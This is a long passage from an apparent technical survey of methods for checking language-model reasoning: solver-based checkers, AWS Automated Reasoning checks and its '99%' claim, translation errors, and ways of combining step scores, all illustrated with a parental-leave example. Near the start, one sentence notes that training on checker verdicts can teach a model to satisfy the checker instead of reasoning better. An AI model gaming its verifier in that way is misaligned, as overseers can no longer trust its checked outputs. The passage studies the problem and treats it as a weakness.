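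Feng and colleagues also used the verdicts to choose training data for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Training on randomly chosen chains from Claude left its ProofWriter accuracy at about 47%, while training on chains that had passed raised it to 51.1%. On BioASQ, random chains gave 78.5% and passing chains 79.7%. A further round of training, which taught the model to prefer passing chains to failing ones, raised pass rates by about 4 points but hardly changed accuracy. Such training can teach a model to satisfy the checker instead of reasoning better.

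VeriCoT waits for the whole chain, so later steps may already have built on a mistake. In *LogicTrack* (2026), Hu, Yang and colleagues check each step before the model writes the next one. The model has to state the premises it uses, any background assumptions, and its conclusion. Another model translates these, and the solver tests whether the premises and assumptions can all be true while the conclusion is false. The step then gets a score:

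score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background assumptions are acceptable and none of them conflict. Otherwise it is 0. Verification is 1 if the solver proves the step, and 0 if the solver refutes it or can't parse the formula. An undecided step gets partial credit, α, because the problem may be too hard for the solver. The weight λ sets how much each part counts. If the step's score or the average so far is too low, the model rewrites the step using the error report.

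Partial credit is a weakness if the aim is to find missing premises. The solver neither proves nor refutes the Dana step, although the problem is easy. If λ and α are both 0.5, the step scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, since its stated premises come from the handbook and the question. With that score, the step would pass a lenient threshold.

Hu and colleagues tested LogicTrack with seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems, which makes 56 combinations. The share of steps that the solver couldn't verify fell in 52 of them. Accuracy rose in 29, fell in 18 and stayed the same in 9. It rose most for GPT-4o mini on ProofWriter, from 54.3% to 79.9%. On the tax questions, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell slightly and its share of unverified steps rose.

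Some of the fall in unverified steps follows from LogicTrack's design, because the model has to rewrite steps until they pass the same solver's check. Hu and colleagues tested each half of the score alone on the tax questions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% without LogicTrack to 71.0% with only the fidelity score and 73.2% with only the solver's result. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with fidelity alone (64.0%) than with the solver alone (62.5%). Much of the improvement in answers may therefore come from making the model state its premises and checking where they came from.

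### A deployed system for company policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has offered a solver-based checker called Automated Reasoning checks since August 2025. It is meant for questions like Dana's, where a company wants a chatbot's answers to follow a written policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* uses a parental-leave policy as its example.

A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook. Language models extract variables, such as "isFullTime" and "tenureMonths", and write rules that relate them. One rule in the documentation is

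`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

where "=>" means "if … then" and the operator comes before the things it applies to. The customer can inspect, test and correct the rules, which then serve for every later question. VeriCoT, by contrast, translates its source premises again for each chain.

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into premises and claims. For Dana, the premise is that tenureMonths is 14, and the claim is that Dana is eligible. A solver then checks each claim against the premises and the policy. The table shows the possible findings, with examples based on Dana's handbook.

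| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The policy and premises entail the claim. | A full-time employee with 14 months' service qualifies. |
| INVALID | The policy and premises contradict the claim. | A part-time employee with 14 months' service qualifies. |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false. | Someone with 14 months' service qualifies. |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises conflict with each other or the policy. | The employee works both full time and part time. |
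| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translating models disagree. | The employee has worked "on and off" for 14 months. |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The policy has no variables for the text. | The answer is about parking. |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the logic exceeds the system's limits. | The answer is a very long document. |

If an answer contains several claims, its overall result is the worst finding among them. AWS ranks an ambiguous translation worse than a contradiction.

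For a SATISFIABLE finding, the service returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, as in the Dana table above. The chatbot can then ask about Dana's hours or change its answer to "Dana qualifies if Dana works full time", which the solver can prove. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only reports findings, without blocking or rewriting anything, and the customer's application decides what to do with them.

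An and colleagues, who work mostly at AWS, tested how well a model could use this feedback to revise answers about policies from six businesses. The share of answers that the service labeled VALID rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Within five rounds, the model fixed 69% of the SATISFIABLE answers but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations, which usually needed a change to the policy's variables. The same service was used to check the revised answers, so these figures measure how many answers fit the formal policy, not how many people found correct.

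A VALID finding covers only what the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the service may return VALID for the claim. The service should also list the part it couldn't translate, so an application needs to check that list before showing the answer.

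### The evidence behind "up to 99%"

The launch announcement, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), doesn't define the 99% figure in its title or describe a test. Another announcement from the same month, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), describes it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". AWS still advertised "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

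The closest published evidence is the paper with the park example. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted its first version in November 2025, three months after the launch. In the version by An and colleagues, the headline measure is "soundness":

soundness = 1 − (false approvals / all decisions)

The test ran 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, 377 valid and 186 invalid, through the service three times each. Of the 1,689 resulting decisions, 10 were false approvals, which gives the service a score of 99.4%.

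A checker can score well on this measure by being cautious, as An and colleagues acknowledge. One that approved nothing would score 100%. Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The service approved 1.8% of the answers that weren't valid. At that rate, if only a tenth of a chatbot's answers weren't valid, soundness would be 99.8% without any improvement in the checker.

The other measures look very different. Precision and recall in the table are for approving valid answers, not catching faulty ones. LINC is an earlier research system that also translates text into formulas for a solver.

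| Method | False approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| LINC | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Three votes from a model judge, all agree | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

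Out of every 1,000 decisions with this mix of answers, the service would approve about 100 valid answers and 6 faulty ones. It would withhold approval from about 570 valid answers and 324 faulty ones. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4%. If "detecting correct responses" means approving valid answers, the service detected 14.9% of them.

About 1 in 18 of the service's approvals was wrong, compared with 1 in 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which approved almost four times as many valid answers. The service is a reasonable choice for a company that considers false approvals very harmful and can send unapproved answers to a person. But a user who reads "99% accuracy" would probably expect different results.

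Two features of the test limit how widely its results apply. An and colleagues made most of the faulty answers mechanically, by removing conditions, reversing conclusions or combining contradictory conditions, so a chatbot's real mistakes may be harder or easier to catch. The test also used uncorrected automatic translations of the policies, which probably lowered recall.

A small study of an airline's refund policy suggests how much correction can help. On 62 test cases, the uncorrected policy produced 2 false approvals (96.8% soundness), and recall was 25%. After people spent several hours correcting it, there were no false approvals, and recall was 45.5%. However, they could run about two thirds of the test cases as they worked.

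### A proof about the wrong sentence

The solver's proof applies to the formulas. Feng and colleagues state that VeriCoT can't guarantee that the original reasoning or its premises are correct. AWS similarly says its guarantee holds only if the translation is right.

In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026), Thatikonda, Han and colleagues separate translation errors into two kinds. Syntax errors break the rules of the formal language, such as when a model writes "Sees(Tiger, Mouse)" in one formula and "Sees(Mouse)" in another, although a relation must always have the same number of terms. A parser or solver can report these errors, and the model can try again. Errors of meaning produce a well-formed formula that misstates the sentence, so the software cannot detect them.

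Their results suggest roughly how common the second kind can be. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to translate problems from FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in fairly natural English. The solver could run 60% of the translations, but the model got only 40% of the answers right, so about a third of the translations that ran led to a wrong answer. Larger models should do better, but the solver still couldn't detect their errors of meaning.

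In the leave example, leaving out one word is enough. If the translator drops "full-time" from the first rule, the premises become:

- Q ↔ m ≥ 12
- ¬F → (Q ↔ m ≥ 18)
- m = 14

The first and third premises now entail that Dana qualifies. Under the second, a part-time employee with 14 months wouldn't qualify, so the solver can also conclude that Dana works full time. The solver gives no warning because the premises don't contradict each other. Its proof of the missing fact is valid but depends entirely on a mistranslation.

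Other errors lead to rejections. If one formula calls the variable "fullTime" and another calls it "fullTimeEmployee", the solver treats the two as unrelated. The choice between "more than 12" and "at least 12" makes no difference to Dana, but it changes the result for someone with exactly 12 months.

One defense is to translate the text several times and compare the results. The default setting in Automated Reasoning checks requires three translations to agree, and the solver tests whether they mean the same thing. In An and colleagues' test, this cut false approvals from 27 to 10 but nearly halved recall. Comparing translations can't catch a mistake that all the models make, such as misreading an ambiguous rule in the same way.

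People can also check the policy using scenarios, which they can judge without reading formulas. AWS's service generates scenarios from the policy and asks the customer whether each could happen. Suppose the translator wrote that full-time staff qualify if they have 12 months' service and part-time staff qualify if they have 18, but left out "only if". The solver could then produce a scenario in which a part-time employee with 14 months' service qualifies. Someone in the personnel department would see at once that this is wrong and that the policy lacks a rule.

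### Matching phrases instead of translating them

VANESSA, the checker that Sadeddine and Suchanek tested on their collection of annotated reasoning steps, avoids much of the translation. It uses fixed grammatical patterns to split sentences at words such as "and", "or" and "if", and leaves the pieces as ordinary phrases. An entailment model then compares the phrases. If it labels "Dana is a full-time employee" as entailing "Dana works full time", VANESSA adds that link as a rule. A solver then uses the rules to check whether the step's conclusion follows from its premises.

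Sadeddine and Suchanek also changed the solver's rules of inference. Standard logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever B is true, even if A is unrelated to B, and it lets contradictory premises prove anything. Their solver blocks both kinds of proof. They tested VANESSA on ProofWriter steps, some of which they had altered by negating a statement. Of the steps VANESSA approved, 99% were valid, compared with 70% when it used a conventional solver.

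The table compares methods on steps that Llama 3 wrote for FOLIO problems and on steps from EntailmentBank, the collection of science explanations, with some statements negated. Precision and recall are again for approving valid steps. The last three methods used the small model Llama 3 8B.

| Method | FOLIO, precision / recall | EntailmentBank, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| VANESSA, identical phrases only | 97% / 26% | 78% / 4% |
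| VANESSA with an entailment model | 81% / 64% | 76% / 69% |
| LINC, full translation into formulas | 87% / 55% | 76% / 26% |
| Entailment model alone | 74% / 89% | 67% / 99% |

Exact matching is reliable on FOLIO but fails when the wording varies, as it does in EntailmentBank. LINC had a similar problem and failed to process 45% of the EntailmentBank steps. Phrase matching recovered many of the valid steps but lowered precision somewhat on FOLIO.

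It also brings back the weakness of the model that does the matching. VANESSA approved a step that concluded "Djokovic is a professional tennis player" from "all professional tennis players are athletes" and "Djokovic is an athlete". The error came from the entailment model, not the solver. The entailment model had judged that being an athlete entails being a professional tennis player, probably because of what it had learned about Djokovic. Faulty entailments like this were the main cause of false approvals on FOLIO.

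These links are at least short enough for a person to check. Sadeddine and Suchanek's *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment* adapts VANESSA to answer yes-or-no questions and marks each link in the proof. In one example, it proves in 14 lines that Lisa is fond of chocolate, and only four lines depend on the entailment model. One of them is that the "biggest tomato lover I know" likes eating tomatoes. The reader can check those four and rely on the solver and the parser for the other ten.

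## Combining uncertain verdicts

If four lines of a proof depend on an entailment model, the proof can fail at any of them. Similarly, in most premise trees, each leaf and step has either a verdict that could be wrong or a confidence score, and the checker has to combine these into one verdict on the answer.

### Reject, take the weakest step, or multiply

Suppose an answer depends on ten steps, and each has a 0.95 chance of being right.

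| Rule | Result for the ten steps | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if any step fails | Accept or reject | The checker almost never rejects a good step |
| Take the weakest step | 0.95 | If any step is wrong, the weakest one is too |
| Multiply | 0.60 | Steps go wrong independently |
| Average | 0.95 | Strong steps can make up for a weak one |

VeriCoT and HalluTree reject an answer if any part of it fails. That makes sense when the verdicts are certain, but when they aren't, small error rates compound over many steps. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, and its mistakes are independent, a sound ten-step answer passes with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the checker rejects about 40% of sound ten-step answers and 64% of sound twenty-step ones. To reject only 5% of sound ten-step answers, it could wrongly reject at most about 0.5% of good steps.

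NELLIE takes the weakest step and Entailer multiplies. If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the step scores give only a range for the chance that all n steps are right:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all right) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The probability that all ten steps are right can range from 0.50 to 0.95. The lower end applies if no two steps ever fail together, so the ten 5% risks add up to 50%. The upper end is the weakest-step score. Suppose a single misreading makes all ten steps wrong 4% of the time, and otherwise each step fails independently about 1% of the time. Each step is then right 95% of the time, and all ten are right 86% of the time, well above the 60% given by multiplying the ten step scores.

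Even a correct product is only the probability that this argument holds. The claim could be true for a reason the tree leaves out, so the product is a lower bound on the claim's probability. The two are equal if the premises are necessary as well as sufficient.

The rule for combining step scores may matter little when the scores are used only to rank alternatives. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports similar results from the product, minimum and mean when step scores guided a small math model's choice of what to write next. The rule matters more when someone has to set a cutoff or read the combined score as a probability.

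### Limiting false rejections of whole answers

One remedy for the 40% problem is to limit false rejections of whole answers instead of single steps. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematical solutions. A model looks for possible errors in the full solution and in smaller parts of it. A separate prompt is then run 16 times for each proposed error to judge whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the highest share of "yes" votes that any proposed error receives. The checker rejects the solution if its score reaches a cutoff, which is set to catch the most invalid solutions while rejecting at most, say, 5% of valid ones.

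At that 5% limit, the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 70% of invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, compared with 38% when it voted 16 times on whole solutions. On research-level problems, it rejected 58%, compared with 36% by voting. Nie and colleagues chose the cutoffs on the same solutions they used for these results, so performance on new problems could be worse. The method was also sensitive to the limit. When they allowed no false rejections, it caught none of the invalid Putnam solutions until they trained the model that judges the proposed errors. It then caught 86%.

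### Steps that depend on uncertain steps

Multiplying step scores can count the same doubt twice, because a step's score may already reflect doubt about its premises. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a method that handles this by simulation. ARES starts with the given facts and goes through the steps in order. At each step, an entailment model estimates the probability that the step follows from the statements kept so far, and ARES keeps the step with that probability. It repeats this many times and averages each step's probabilities.

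Suppose step 1 follows from the question with probability 0.8. Step 2 follows with probability 0.9 if step 1 is kept and 0.1 if it isn't. Step 2 then scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The chance that both steps hold is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, whereas multiplying the two final scores would give 0.8 × 0.74 ≈ 0.59.

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested ARES with GPT-4o mini, an older model, on artificial proofs with a missing rule. ARES had a macro-F1 of 90%, compared with 63% for the same model judging the whole chain. On proofs of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89% or above, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%. On more natural math solutions, ARES scored 64.0% and the whole-chain judge 64.3%. The researchers say that errors carry forward less often in natural datasets, and that annotators don't always mark the ones that do.

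ARES has a statistical guarantee that covers only sampling error. For a ten-step chain, 265 runs are enough to bring every score within 0.1 of its long-run average with 90% probability. If the entailment model is wrong, that average is wrong too, and more runs don't correct it.

### Belief Tree Propagation

The calculations so far treat a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance of being true. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how often a model gives such scores to true statements and to false ones. Its method, BTProp, treats each statement's truth as a hidden variable, Z, and the model's confidence score, S, as a noisy observation of Z.

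The "emission table" gives the probability that a true statement, and that a false one, will score in each range. Hou and colleagues estimated it for GPT-3.5 Turbo from labeled statements in 120 machine-written biographies. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the probability that a statement scoring in that range is true, if it was equally likely to be true or false before the model scored it.

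| Confidence score | Share of true statements | Share of false statements | Chance of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 12% | 30% | 0.29 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 5% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 10% | 15% | 0.40 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 8% | 13% | 0.38 |
| 0.9 or above | 65% | 32% | 0.67 |

One sentence in the paper attributes the 65% to false statements, but that contradicts the table and would make high confidence a sign of error. Even when the table is read correctly, the scores are weak evidence. If the probability that a statement is true starts at 0.5, a score of 0.95 raises it only to 0.67, and a score of 0.8 lowers it to 0.38.

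BTProp then has the model write related statements, which become the children of the original. A child can be a premise of its parent, as in an ordinary premise tree, but it can also be a consequence of the parent or contradict it. An entailment model labels each relation, and a "transition table" gives the chance that the child is true in each case. The last two columns below, calculated from both tables, show how much a child's score multiplies the parent's odds of being true (the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false).

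| Relation | Child true if parent true | Child true if parent false | Child scores 0.95 | Child scores 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child are equivalent | 1 | 0 | × 2.03 | × 0.40 |
| Parent entails child | 1 | 0.5 | × 1.34 | × 0.57 |
| Child entails parent | 0.5 | 0 | × 1.52 | × 0.70 |
| Parent and child contradict | 0 | 0.5 | × 0.66 | × 1.43 |

The 0.5 entries are assumptions, used where logic leaves the child's truth open.

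To combine the scores, let β(z, u) be the probability of all the scores at statement u and below it, given that u has truth value z. For a leaf, this is just the entry in the emission table. For any other statement, BTProp makes two assumptions. A statement's score depends only on whether that statement is true, and once the parent's truth is fixed, the branches below it are independent. The probabilities of the branches can then be multiplied:

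β(z, u) = p(S_u | Z_u = z) × ∏ᵥ ∑ₖ p(Z_v = k | Z_u = z) β(k, v).

The product is over the children v, and the sum is over whether each child is true or false. The calculation goes from the leaves up to the root. If the root started with an even chance of being true, its final probability is β(true, root) / [β(true, root) + β(false, root)].

Hou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a true statement about what determines a star's temperature, which the model scores at only 0.1. On its own, that score gives a probability of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.30) = 0.29. Now suppose this statement, the root, has two children: a statement it entails, scored 0.95, and one that contradicts it, scored 0.1.

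- **If the root is true**, the entailed child must be true, and its score has probability 0.65. The contradictory child must be false, and its score has probability 0.30. With the root's own score, β = 0.12 × 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.0234.
- **If the root is false**, either child could be true or false. Their scores have probabilities 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.485 and 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.21. With the root's own score, β = 0.30 × 0.485 × 0.21 ≈ 0.0306.

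The root's probability rises to 0.0234 / (0.0234 + 0.0306) = 0.43. A second pair with the same scores raises it to 0.59, so BTProp rates the statement as more likely true than false.

If a compound statement is true, all of its m parts are true. If it is false, BTProp considers the other 2ᵐ − 1 combinations of true and false parts equally likely. Suppose the statement is that full-time staff qualify after 12 months, Dana has 14 months' service and Dana works full time. If the parts score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1, multiplying the scores gives 0.09. BTProp's tables instead multiply the odds of the whole statement by 1.03, leaving them almost unchanged. This is because, on these assumptions, a false three-part statement has an average of 1.7 false parts, so two high scores offset one low one. This is a poor fit for the Dana answer, where a single missing fact determines whether she qualifies.

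BTProp also assumes that each root starts with an even chance of being true. If 90% of similar statements were true, a root scored 0.1 would have a probability of 0.78 rather than 0.29 before BTProp used any of its children. Changing the starting chance for every root alters these probabilities but not their order, so a bad choice wouldn't show up in AUROC. In tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, BTProp's AUROC was 3 to 8 points higher than that of the model's direct scores.

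### When the errors are not independent

The second pair of children raised the star statement's probability from 0.43 to 0.59 because BTProp treated the pair as new evidence. If the pair only paraphrased the first, the probability should have stayed at 0.43. BTProp's prompts make such repetition likely because the model first labels a statement true or false and then writes premises to explain that label. The same error can therefore affect both the premises and their scores.

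The same thing could happen with Dana's hours. Suppose the model scores "Dana works full time" at 0.95, "Dana works more than 20 hours a week" at 0.95 and "Dana works part time" at 0.1. If the first statement is the root, BTProp raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.80, even though all three scores may come from the same guess about a typical employee.

In a real example from Hou and colleagues, the model gave a high score to a false date of death for Adiele Afigbo, then produced three other versions of the date. BTProp treats these as corrections and uses a separate emission table for them, which gives each one a probability of 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each correction therefore multiplies the odds that the original date is true by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and all three together multiply them by 0.064. If the original date scored at least 0.9, its probability falls from 0.67 to 0.12.

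But a person has only one date of death, so at most one of the three corrections can be true. Together they can therefore multiply the odds by no less than 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the probability can't fall below 0.34. The independence assumption makes the evidence look at least four times as strong as it is. BTProp correctly lowered the date's probability, but lowered it too far.

### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

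King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, use a tree to judge the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a code editor or a company database. The root claim is that the agent completed its task. The method has four stages:

1. A language model splits the root into sub-claims that are each necessary and together sufficient. For a bug fix, these might be "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". It also restates general claims in terms of the task, such as "the modified loop processes every intended index exactly once".
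2. The model goes through the record of the agent's actions and links evidence to each leaf, labeling it as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified.
3. A separate call scores each leaf, using its evidence and a shortened record.
4. A program multiplies the leaf scores.

The aim is calibration, meaning that scores match how often the claims are true. If an estimator is well calibrated, about 80% of the tasks it scores at 0.8 succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups tasks with similar scores and averages the gap between the score and the success rate, so lower is better. The table compares the method with asking the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B, directly for a confidence score. The "rescaled" rows show ECE after King and colleagues used separate labeled data to correct each method's overall tendency to be too confident or too cautious.

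| | SWE-bench Verified (software) | EnterpriseOps-Gym (office systems) | SkillsBench (long tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 73% | 39% | 49% |
| ECE, asked directly | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| ECE, reasoning graph | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| ECE, asked directly, rescaled | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| ECE, reasoning graph, rescaled | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| AUROC, asked directly | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
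| AUROC, reasoning graph | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The graph made the scores much better calibrated but hardly better at separating successes from failures, and on SWE-bench Verified it made them worse at separating the two. Much of the calibration gain seems to come from multiplication lowering scores that were too high. On EnterpriseOps-Gym and SkillsBench, rescaling the direct scores closed about 90% of the gap to the original graph scores, although rescaling, unlike the graph, needs labeled examples.

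Tests on development data support this explanation. When King and colleagues built the graph but asked for a single score for the root, ECE was 0.35, compared with 0.10 when they scored the leaves and multiplied the scores. They also compared several rules for combining scores on the same graphs. On office tasks, ECE was 0.51 with the average, 0.28 with the weakest leaf, 0.25 with a version of BTProp's calculation and 0.13 with the product. However, the weakest leaf ranked these tasks better than the product, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.67. On a set of software tasks, the version of BTProp's calculation had a lower ECE than the product, at 0.07 against 0.11.

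Multiplication can also lower scores too far. With GPT-5.6 Sol building the graphs and scoring the leaves, the average score on EnterpriseOps-Gym was 0.15, although 39% of the tasks succeeded. This could happen if the sub-claims tend to succeed or fail together. King and colleagues looked for obvious overlap by having three models judge pairs of sub-claims with the same parent. Depending on the benchmark and the models, 77% to 97% of pairs passed, meaning that neither sub-claim entailed or contradicted the other. Pairs that pass may still be dependent, since one mistake can cause two seemingly unrelated requirements to fail.

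A reader can trace a bad score to its source. In one successful office task, the system rejected the agent's first attempt to create a support case because it used an invalid status. The agent corrected the status, but the graph recorded only the rejection, so one leaf scored 0.10 and the root fell to 0.08. Anyone who followed that leaf back to the record could find the correction and overrule the score.

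The treatment of unverified leaves is a bigger problem for a checker looking for missing premises. The scoring prompt has the model estimate how likely an unverified claim is to be true, so a guess can count as support, as in Entailer. If "Dana works full time" gets 0.8 and the other two leaves get 0.99, the answer scores 0.78. A reader could mistake that for moderate confidence in the answer and miss that nobody has checked Dana's hours, so the application should show the "unverified" label alongside the score.

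### Why calibration needs false statements

BTProp's emission table shows why calibration needs false examples as well as true ones. In it, 65% of true statements score 0.9 or above, but how much such a score should change the estimate depends on how many false statements also score that high. If 65% did, a statement with an even chance of being true would stay at 0.50. If only 5% did, its chance would rise to 0.93. Labeled false statements put the figure at 32%, which gives 0.67. Nie and colleagues need only valid solutions to check whether a cutoff keeps false rejections within the limit, but they need invalid ones to find out how many errors it catches.

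Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a related result about detecting hallucinations. Let K be the set of all true statements and G the set of statements a language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector has a list of candidate sets L₁, L₂, …, one of which is K, and it can test whether any given statement is in a candidate or in G. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears. After each one, it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

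The first theorem is that a detector can succeed for a list of candidates exactly when some procedure can identify K, the set of true statements, from the same examples. If K can be identified, a detector can compare more and more of the model's output G with it. Conversely, if a detector exists, the procedure discards every candidate that lacks one of the examples and runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were the model's output. This eventually exposes the candidates that contain false statements.

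Identification is often impossible. Suppose the candidates for K are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive integers, and suppose the model can produce every positive integer. The detector receives the examples 1, 2, 3, … and at some point must guess that the model doesn't hallucinate, because K may be the full set. If the examples then repeat without going higher, K may be one of the finite sets, and the detector must eventually change its guess. An adversary can then make the examples rise again and repeat this cycle forever, so the detector's guesses never settle.

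The computer scientist Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when each candidate has a finite "tell-tale" set of members that no smaller candidate inside it contains in full. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that even the regular languages, a basic class of text patterns in computer science, fail this condition.

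Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which each candidate is the set of multiples of some number, and mistakenly say that no detector can succeed there. The tell-tale for the multiples of 6 is the number 6, because any candidate that contains 6 also contains all its multiples. A detector can identify K by taking the greatest common divisor of the examples. The error doesn't affect the theorem.

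Their second theorem proves that detection is always possible if the detector receives every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector only has to check whether the model can produce any statement labeled false. It will eventually receive such a statement if the model hallucinates, and otherwise it will never raise a false alarm.

These theorems are about whether a model given unlimited examples ever produces a false statement. They don't cover the accuracy of a confidence score for one answer, how many labels a practical checker needs, or how many wrong labels it can tolerate. The negative result also doesn't rule out checking premises against documents. A handbook that limits the 12-month rule to full-time staff shows that "all staff qualify after 12 months" is false, and a detector trained only on true statements lacks this kind of information.

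## How premise trees go wrong

A premise tree can pass every check and still support a false claim. The person checking usually notices only a symptom, such as a wrong answer whose sources are all correct, and has to work back to the cause.

### The premises are true, but the answer is wrong

The most likely cause is a bad step, in which the premises are true but don't imply the claim, as in NELLIE's proof that penguins can fly. Alongside TreeWise, Weir and colleagues built a test set called RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment) to measure how well models recognize such steps. It contains about 1,000 arguments, each with two or three premises, that GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote to support answers to science and HotpotQA questions.

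Two researchers scored each argument from 1 to 5 on several scales:

- Relevance is low if a premise, taken by itself, makes no difference to whether the claim follows.
- Redundancy is a problem if removing a premise makes no difference when the others are present.
- Factuality is whether a premise is true. The researchers scored this only for the science questions.
- Sufficiency is whether the premises together give enough reason to accept the claim.

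An argument passes if its sufficiency score is 4 or 5. Only 27% passed, while 49% had an irrelevant premise and 36% had a redundant one. One failed argument concludes that erosion best explains why the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that the canyon's landscape has become wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but they don't show that erosion caused the widening, so the argument scored 2.

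With the scoring rules and some examples in its prompt, GPT-4 accepted 90% of the valid science arguments, but only 55% of the arguments it accepted were valid. ChatGPT accepted 97% of the valid ones, but only 31% of those it accepted were valid. A checker that accepted every argument in RDTE would be right 27% of the time. A small classifier trained on GPT-4's judgments accepted 57% of the valid arguments, and 68% of those it accepted were valid.

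The same GPT-4 prompt had a precision of 92% on BaRDa, an older collection that keeps only arguments that annotators agreed on. Part of the difference is that annotators had labeled most arguments in BaRDa's source collections as valid, which makes high precision easier to reach. Even so, a checker that does well on clear cases may do much worse on the arguments a tree search produces.

These models are old, and newer ones may be better judges, at least of formal puzzles. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared gpt-oss-120b's verdicts on 20 written proofs with their own. They agreed with all 10 verdicts on one model's proofs. On the other 10, they found gpt-oss-120b almost always right but slightly too strict. The sample is small, and the puzzles state all their premises, which most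 everyday arguments don't.

RDTE's scoring rules also leave room for disagreement about the Dana answer. An argument with "substantial missing information" gets a 3, but one with a minor gap that wouldn't trouble an ordinary reader can get a 4 and pass. So the assistant's step passes if the judge considers Dana's hours a minor detail.

To test a suspicious step, the checker can look for a scenario in which every premise is true and the claim is false. It can also remove the premises one at a time to see which ones matter. If a premise is missing, the checker can fix the step by adding that premise to the tree and looking for a source for it. If the checker uses confidence scores, a strict cutoff for steps is usually better than a lenient one, because rejecting a good step only leads to another search.

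### A new fact overturns the answer

Suppose Dana confirms working full time, so every leaf has a source and a solver proves the claim. Then someone in personnel points out that Dana has resigned, and that another page of the handbook excludes staff who have given notice. The 12-month rule is defeasible, meaning it generally holds but a further fact can defeat it.

Ordinary logic handles this badly because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If the checker adds the exclusion and the resignation to the earlier formulas, one rule entails that Dana qualifies and the other entails that Dana doesn't. The premises then contradict each other, and the solver has no basis for giving either rule precedence.

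Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, use a logic language in which one rule can override another. The leave policy would become:

- Someone qualifies if that person works full time and has at least 12 months' service.
- Someone does not qualify if that person has given notice.
- The rule about notice overrides the rule about service.

In this method, a language model selects the relevant rules from a long document, lists the concepts and facts involved, and translates them into a formal language. A program discards any rules that don't compile and runs the rest. The language model then receives the remaining rules and any results, and decides whether the text entails the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. An exception can therefore be lost when the model selects the rules or when the program discards those that don't compile.

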